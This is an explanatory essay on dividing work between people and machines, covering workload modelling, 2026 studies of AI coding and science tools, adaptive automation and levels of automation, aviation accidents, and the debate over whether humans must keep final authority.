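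Crew members were busy between 8% and 70% of the time. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at 70 to 80%, so a conventional workload check would have raised little concern. The rate of task switching looked much worse. In the fast wartime version, one manager had to switch tasks 54 times an hour, or every 67 seconds. During one five-minute period, an operator had to switch every 20 seconds, nearly always to a problem he had to reason through, and interact with the control system 19 times. Neerincx expected him to fall behind and delay the rest of the crew.

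Neerincx recommended a more coherent interface that made switching efficient and perhaps helped people return to tasks they had left running. But development had already started, and the analysts had difficulty getting their advice into the process. Design advice based on forecasts is most useful early, when the system is still vague and the forecasts are least certain.

The load model is supported by an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a frigate's control centre, where performance dropped substantially in the problem regions. However, the timelines are based on the crew following the procedures the analysts wrote down. A real crew might find shortcuts, divide the work differently, or ignore a function that took more effort than it was worth. The method can show that a planned way of working is too demanding, but it can't predict what people will do instead.

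Neerincx also designed software to reduce the load on a ship's bridge. In one of his scenarios, a short circuit sets a cooling pump on fire, and five minutes after the fire alarm the engine shuts down from overheating. The officer has to handle both emergencies and realise that they are connected. The software ranks the emergencies and lists the steps for each. In an evaluation with 57 naval cadets, support of this kind substantially improved performance, especially under high load. The researchers saw no sign that cadets followed incorrect advice automatically or lost track of the situation. The project team postponed a function that would suggest links between alarms, partly because nobody had shown that it worked.

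The cadets' results are good evidence about early use, but weaker evidence about the habits officers would develop after a year with the software, when they might no longer remember the procedures without it.

In his 2023 lecture, Hollnagel describes design as telling stories about the future, and lists four properties of these stories. There are always several versions of what a change will do (plurality), and they are necessarily vague about the future work (underspecification). Some are based on research and others on hope or hype (groundedness). Designers can be overconfident and disregard possible harms (calibration). Neerincx's fast and slow timelines allow for plurality, and the simulator experiments provide some grounding. Someone would have to count the switches aboard the finished frigate to judge the calibration. Annett complained that analysts rarely report this kind of follow-up.

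### AI tools at work

Five studies from 2026 on how people work with AI tools are relevant to Hollnagel's theory, though none was designed to test it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer to double within a year, with the help of AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

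The target covered writing code, but colleagues also have to review it. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by having AI review code too. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which human reviewers left comments fell from about 39% to 21%, and they approved about half without comment throughout.

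He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the raw doubling because other things were changing across the company. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The review figures are weaker causal evidence because they are trends within one company with no comparison group. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but does not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

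A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and took about nine months to double. Woods proposes testing designs in use, but a one-month trial here would have understated the gain, and probably the strain on reviewers too.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also report that AI-assisted coding adds to the burden of review, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for the difference.

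Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, according to Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of the scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. For someone with the average saving, that is about an hour and three-quarters or more a week.

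The survey shows what scientists believe has changed, but it can't show what would have happened without AI. Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. A growing backlog of ideas also isn't necessarily bad, because a laboratory with forty ideas and time to test ten may do better than one with only ten, if its scientists can tell which are promising.

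Most of these numbers have a simpler explanation than Hollnagel's. When one step of a process speeds up, work piles up at the next, so anyone who had counted the company's reviewers in early 2025 could have predicted trouble. This supports studying present practice. It also suggests why the outcomes differed. The software company could automate much of its next step, but a biologist who makes a prediction about a protein still has to make the protein and test it.

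Hollnagel's more distinctive claim is that a tool changes how people think about and organise their work. Some evidence supports this too. The share of human-reviewed changes approved without comment rose from a little over half to more than two-thirds, so "reviewed" came to mean less. Managers' output grew the most proportionally, by about 86%, apparently because some who had written little code were contributing again. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists reported a shift towards safer questions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate.

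Choosing what to investigate is planning in Hollnagel's sense, and testing whether the program answers questions well would not reveal a change in that planning. None of these studies compares such effects with the time saved, so they don't show whether the effect on planning is larger. Some advice that fits Hollnagel's principles comes from He and colleagues, who recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer.

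## Dividing control between people and machines

Engineers call dividing work between people and machines function allocation. A software company does this when it decides which code changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. In a chapter of *Human Factors for Engineers* (Sandom and Harvey, 2004), Hollnagel describes three principles for function allocation and rejects two of them.

### Leftovers, lists and overlap

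Under the leftover principle, engineers automate whatever they can and operators do the rest. Hollnagel admits that this makes some sense, because machines do many things faster and more reliably than people, and labour is expensive. But he would accept it only where the machine will always work and never suddenly need help. To guarantee that, a designer has to anticipate every condition, and few systems are that predictable. In other systems, operators have to deal with whatever the designer failed to foresee.

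Under the compensatory principle, designers assign each function to the person or machine that is better at it. The best-known form of the principle is the Fitts list, from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are better at reacting quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once.

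Hollnagel objects that these strengths depend on the situation, and that functions depend on each other. Hollnagel and Dekker say that one part can generally replace another only if the parts don't interact and don't wear much. In the earlier airliner example, a computer that took over the first officer's route planning would also remove the captain's warning of the storm.

The list also becomes outdated because Fitts compared people with the machines of his day. In 2004 Hollnagel thought machines had a long way to go to match people in perception, reasoning and memory, but that is no longer true of much reasoning. As machines improve, a designer who follows the compensatory principle gives them more of the work and ends up close to following the leftover principle.

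Hollnagel favours the complementary principle, which aims to keep the joint system in control under varied conditions and to strengthen people's ability to do their part. In his 2023 lecture, he says designers should deliberately give people and machines overlapping functions, so that either can take over when circumstances change. For example, if both the pilot and the autopilot can hold the aircraft's height, the crew can choose who does it. The overlap costs money because the airline has to pay for the autopilot and also keep the pilots in practice.

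### Bainbridge's ironies

Twenty years before the handbook, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a designer who tries to eliminate unreliable operators still leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators must also monitor a machine that does the job better than they do. Even highly motivated people can't sustain attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

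When the machine breaks down, the operators have to take over with skills that have deteriorated from lack of use, just when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

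### Sharing and trading

Hollnagel's overlapping functions need rules for when to move them between people and machines. Toshiyuki Inagaki (2003) discusses such rules in his handbook chapter, *Adaptive Automation*, and argues that designers should decide "who does what and when", because a fixed allocation suits few real jobs. Pilots usually control both direction and height during take-off, give the computer control of height in the climb, and often let it control both in cruise. They may take back control of one for the landing. With a fixed allocation, the designer would have to automate direction, height, both or neither for the whole flight.

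Inagaki distinguishes two ways for people and computers to work together. Sharing means that both work on the same function at the same time. For example, power steering adds to the driver's strength, a lane-keeping system reduces the driver's effort, and cruise control controls the speed while the driver steers. Trading means that only one of them is responsible at any moment, and control passes between them. Trading is harder to design because the machine must be able to replace the person completely.

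Adaptive automation moves functions between people and machines during operation, according to set criteria such as the operator's workload. Not every change of control counts as adaptive automation. Inagaki imagines pilots preparing for an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use another runway, which lacks the necessary equipment. They have to fly the approach manually, over mountains and under time pressure. Control has moved from the computer to the pilots just when they would have benefited from more help.

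To describe how much the computer does, Inagaki uses a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
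| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

A single system can work at several levels of automation, because collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate functions. An airliner's collision-avoidance system detects other aircraft automatically but only advises the pilots to climb or descend (level 4).

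Inagaki questions whether the computer should always leave the action to people. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had responded at once to a warning about the ground ahead but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki says that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

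### When to switch

The simplest trigger for adaptive automation is a critical event, such as an engine fire. Designers only need a way to detect the event, but the same event may overload one operator and not another.

A system can instead measure the operator's performance, heart rate or pupil size. This suits individuals better, but some people dislike constant monitoring, and the system may detect a problem only after the operator needed help. A third approach uses a model of the operator to predict overload, so it depends on how accurate the model is.

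Any of these triggers can be too sensitive. Inagaki reports that Scallen, Hancock and Duley found very rapid switching disruptive in a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

### The take-off decision

Inagaki's most detailed case is an engine-failure alert during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, but take off and then make an emergency landing if it is above V1. The crew know V1 in advance, and it varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

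The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide what to do and begin stopping the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

Inagaki compared the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does. An expected loss is the sum of each bad outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. In a much simpler example than his model, with invented numbers, one alert in ten is false and the computer always obeys the alert. The pilot recognises half the false alerts but decides too late one time in five.

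| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless stop | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of a late decision | 0 | 20 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.05 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.25 |

The pilot does better far below V1, where there is time to recognise a false alert, but the computer does better just below V1, where hesitation is so harmful. Inagaki reached the same conclusion with his fuller model, and found that at speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation. He proved this mathematically, but the result depends on his assumptions about people. If the pilot in the example never hesitated, the pilot's expected loss near V1 would fall to 0.25, and the pilot should decide at both speeds.

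A better display might also reduce hesitation. A pilot who sees "Engine failure" still has to work out whether to stop or go. Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (1999) that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. They warned that such advice can go out of date quickly, which may affect trust. Inagaki reports that, in experiments with the same colleagues, a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between pilot and computer did.

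### Closing a valve in a reactor

Inagaki and two colleagues also simulated a steam generator tube rupture in a nuclear reactor. One step in the emergency procedure is to close a valve to stop coolant flowing through a particular pipe. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7, varying how reliable the operator and the automation were.

Level 6, where the operator has limited time to veto the action, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, gave the best result for mental workload. The designer therefore has to decide which matters more before choosing a level. The workload figures came from a model of how tasks compete for mental resources, so a test with real operators could give a different ranking.

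### Knowing what the machine is doing

Moving functions back and forth between people and machines can leave people unsure what the machine is currently doing. Researchers call it an "automation surprise" when a machine does something its operators didn't expect, and they wonder what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Inagaki's example is a cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, car A. Another car, C, cuts in between. The driver needs to know which car the system is following:

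| | Driver thinks it is following A | Driver thinks it is following C |
|---|---|---|
| **System is following A** | They agree, but the driver must see C and brake | The driver may wait for the system to brake for C, which it hasn't detected |
| **System is following C** | The car slows for a reason the driver doesn't understand | They agree, but may still hit C if it cut in too abruptly |
| **System has lost its target** | The driver relies on a distance to A that the system isn't keeping | The driver relies on a distance to C that the system isn't keeping |

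Inagaki explains the danger when the system is following car A but the driver thinks it is following car C. He adds that a collision can also happen when the system is following C and the driver knows it. The same reasoning applies to the other combinations of what the system is following and what the driver believes. He recommends that designers list them all and trace the causes of a possible collision in each. One remedy for the worst mismatch is to show the driver which car the system has detected.

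In other cases the person and the machine work against each other. On 26 April 1994 an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the first officer accidentally activated the lever for a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. According to Japan's Accident Investigation Commission, the crew then engaged the autopilots with the go-around mode still on. The captain told the first officer to keep pushing the control wheel forward to descend, and he did. The horizontal stabiliser on the tail moved to its full nose-up position. The aircraft crashed, and the US transport safety board (NTSB, 1994) reported that only 7 of the 271 people on board survived.

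Inagaki explains that the autopilot counteracted the pilot's push as a disturbance. The pilots knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it. The commission also found that they did not know how far out of balance the aircraft had become. FlightGlobal reported that the final investigation blamed the design of the flight-control system as well as pilot error and poor training. A designer who had treated the crew and autopilot as a joint system might have asked what would happen if their control inputs conflicted.

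### Must a human have the final say?

Under the principle of human-centred automation, the human operator must always have final authority. Inagaki says this rules out level 6 and above on the ten-level scale. He disagrees with the principle as a universal rule, and his main evidence is his take-off analysis.

He also quotes William Rouse, who pointed out that people who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found that tired participants were less likely to turn on automation when they should have. However, Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that participants managed one of their tasks more efficiently if they could choose when to use automation. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012), Inagaki and Sheridan argued that whether a human should have final authority depends on the context.

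Hollnagel takes the opposite view in his 2004 chapter. He wants machines to act only on the operator's orders or with the operator's consent, even in response to a problem. When machines act without approval, he argues, operators lose track of what is happening, can only react, and are badly prepared to take over if the machine fails.

His objection is strong when operators have time to follow events, but much weaker when they have one second. Some combat aircraft warn the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and take control only if the pilot doesn't respond. They can't wait for consent because the pilot may be unconscious. Bainbridge also accepted that failures developing within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. She said that if engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

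But "reliable" is a demanding condition. Hollnagel and Dekker cite the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software forced the nose down and, they say, nobody had told the pilots or airlines that it existed. Inagaki also recognises that operators may have to monitor a fallible computer constantly if it can take control from them. His case for machine authority is convincing for brief, clearly defined emergencies in which the sensors are reliable and the operators know what the machine will do, but it doesn't justify giving a machine the final say more generally.

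### One function at a time

Inagaki's approach fits Hollnagel's complementary principle in one respect. A pilot and a computer can trade a function only if both can perform it, and Hollnagel wants this overlap.

But in his lecture, Hollnagel doubts the premises of function allocation: that people and machines have fixed capabilities a designer can use as building blocks, that the system's boundary stays the same when functions move, and that anyone can fully specify the functions a job needs. The take-off model covers one pilot, one computer and one decision. It leaves out what the other pilot is doing, and whether pilots who stop making the decision near V1 will get worse at making it at lower speeds.

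*Function allocation in complex systems* makes a related argument that allocation should be part of designing the whole work system and should involve the people who commission and use that system. Hollnagel concedes that work has to be broken down to some extent, so he can't object to allocation itself. A designer can start with what the joint system must achieve, allocate functions provisionally, and then check how each choice affects the rest of the work.

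### What the experiments found

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation published from 2000 to 2025. Each compared automation that could change its level during the task with fixed automation or manual control.

The studies used different scales, so Johnson converted their results to a common measure, Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples:

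*g* ≈ (average with adaptive automation − average without) ÷ standard deviation

If workload scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a *g* of 0.5 means an improvement of about 10 points. For each result, the last column below shows the share of the comparison group that the average person with adaptive automation would beat, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Approximate *g* | 95% confidence interval | Share of comparison group |
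|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others | 66% |

These benefits are moderate. The safety results mostly come from proxy measures such as situation awareness, because laboratory studies seldom produce accident rates. The workload result is also harder to interpret because the comparison group combines fixed automation with manual control. Almost any useful automation should reduce workload compared with manual control, so part of the benefit may come from automation itself rather than from its ability to adapt.

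Systems triggered by the operator's state had the strongest effects, and those triggered by falling performance had the weakest and least consistent. Some operators worried that the system would take over when they made a mistake.

None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, so Bainbridge's worry about operators who have lost practice remains untested here. Two studies tested participants on the manual task afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. Johnson concludes that well-designed adaptive automation safeguards skills, but this evidence can't support that conclusion.

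Johnson also concludes that people should keep the final say. But her analysis includes both systems where the computer starts the switch and systems where the person does, so the overall averages don't settle the disagreement with Inagaki.

The studies also don't test Hollnagel's joint-system perspective, because a designer could arrive at any of the task divisions they compare with or without it. In a direct test, some teams would design a system using Hollnagel's approach, and others would design one for the same work using their usual methods. Researchers would then compare how well each system kept control, including after months of use.

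### KOMPASS and its successor for AI

The handbook includes *KOMPASS* (Wäfler, Grote and colleagues, 2003), which presents a method for complementary design. Inagaki cites KOMPASS as an example of a strategy that treats people and machines as complementary rather than as competitors for each function.

Toni Wäfler also co-authored a recent method for human-AI work that draws on this tradition. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue that the better an AI performs, the harder it is for people to notice its mistakes. They design the person's role before the interface, because a good interface can't make an impossible role workable.

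Their method has three steps. The team first studies how people actually do the task. It then proposes functions for the AI and checks what each would leave for the human, revising the proposal until the human role is acceptable. It designs the interface only after that. The team can judge the human role by various criteria, including those from KOMPASS. Zinsli and colleagues add two: whether people still regularly use the knowledge they need, and whether they can still learn from experience.

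The example of a fictitious company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems illustrates the method. In one proposal, an AI analyses past projects and generates the requirements for a new system. This fails the knowledge test because staff may no longer understand the project well enough to check the requirements or to plan the system afterwards. In another proposal, staff suggest systems and the AI gives evidence for and against each. This passes because staff still have to think through the options and can learn from the evidence.

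The check follows the effects of one function into the next part of the job, as Hollnagel's approach requires. But the final design gives staff no AI help with analysing project data, even though the company wanted AI partly because it had too many old quotations to use. A search tool that found relevant projects but left the analysis to staff might have been better. The company is invented, so the example shows how to apply the method but doesn't test whether it works. Zinsli and colleagues are still developing and evaluating the method in a European project on electricity networks, railways and air traffic.
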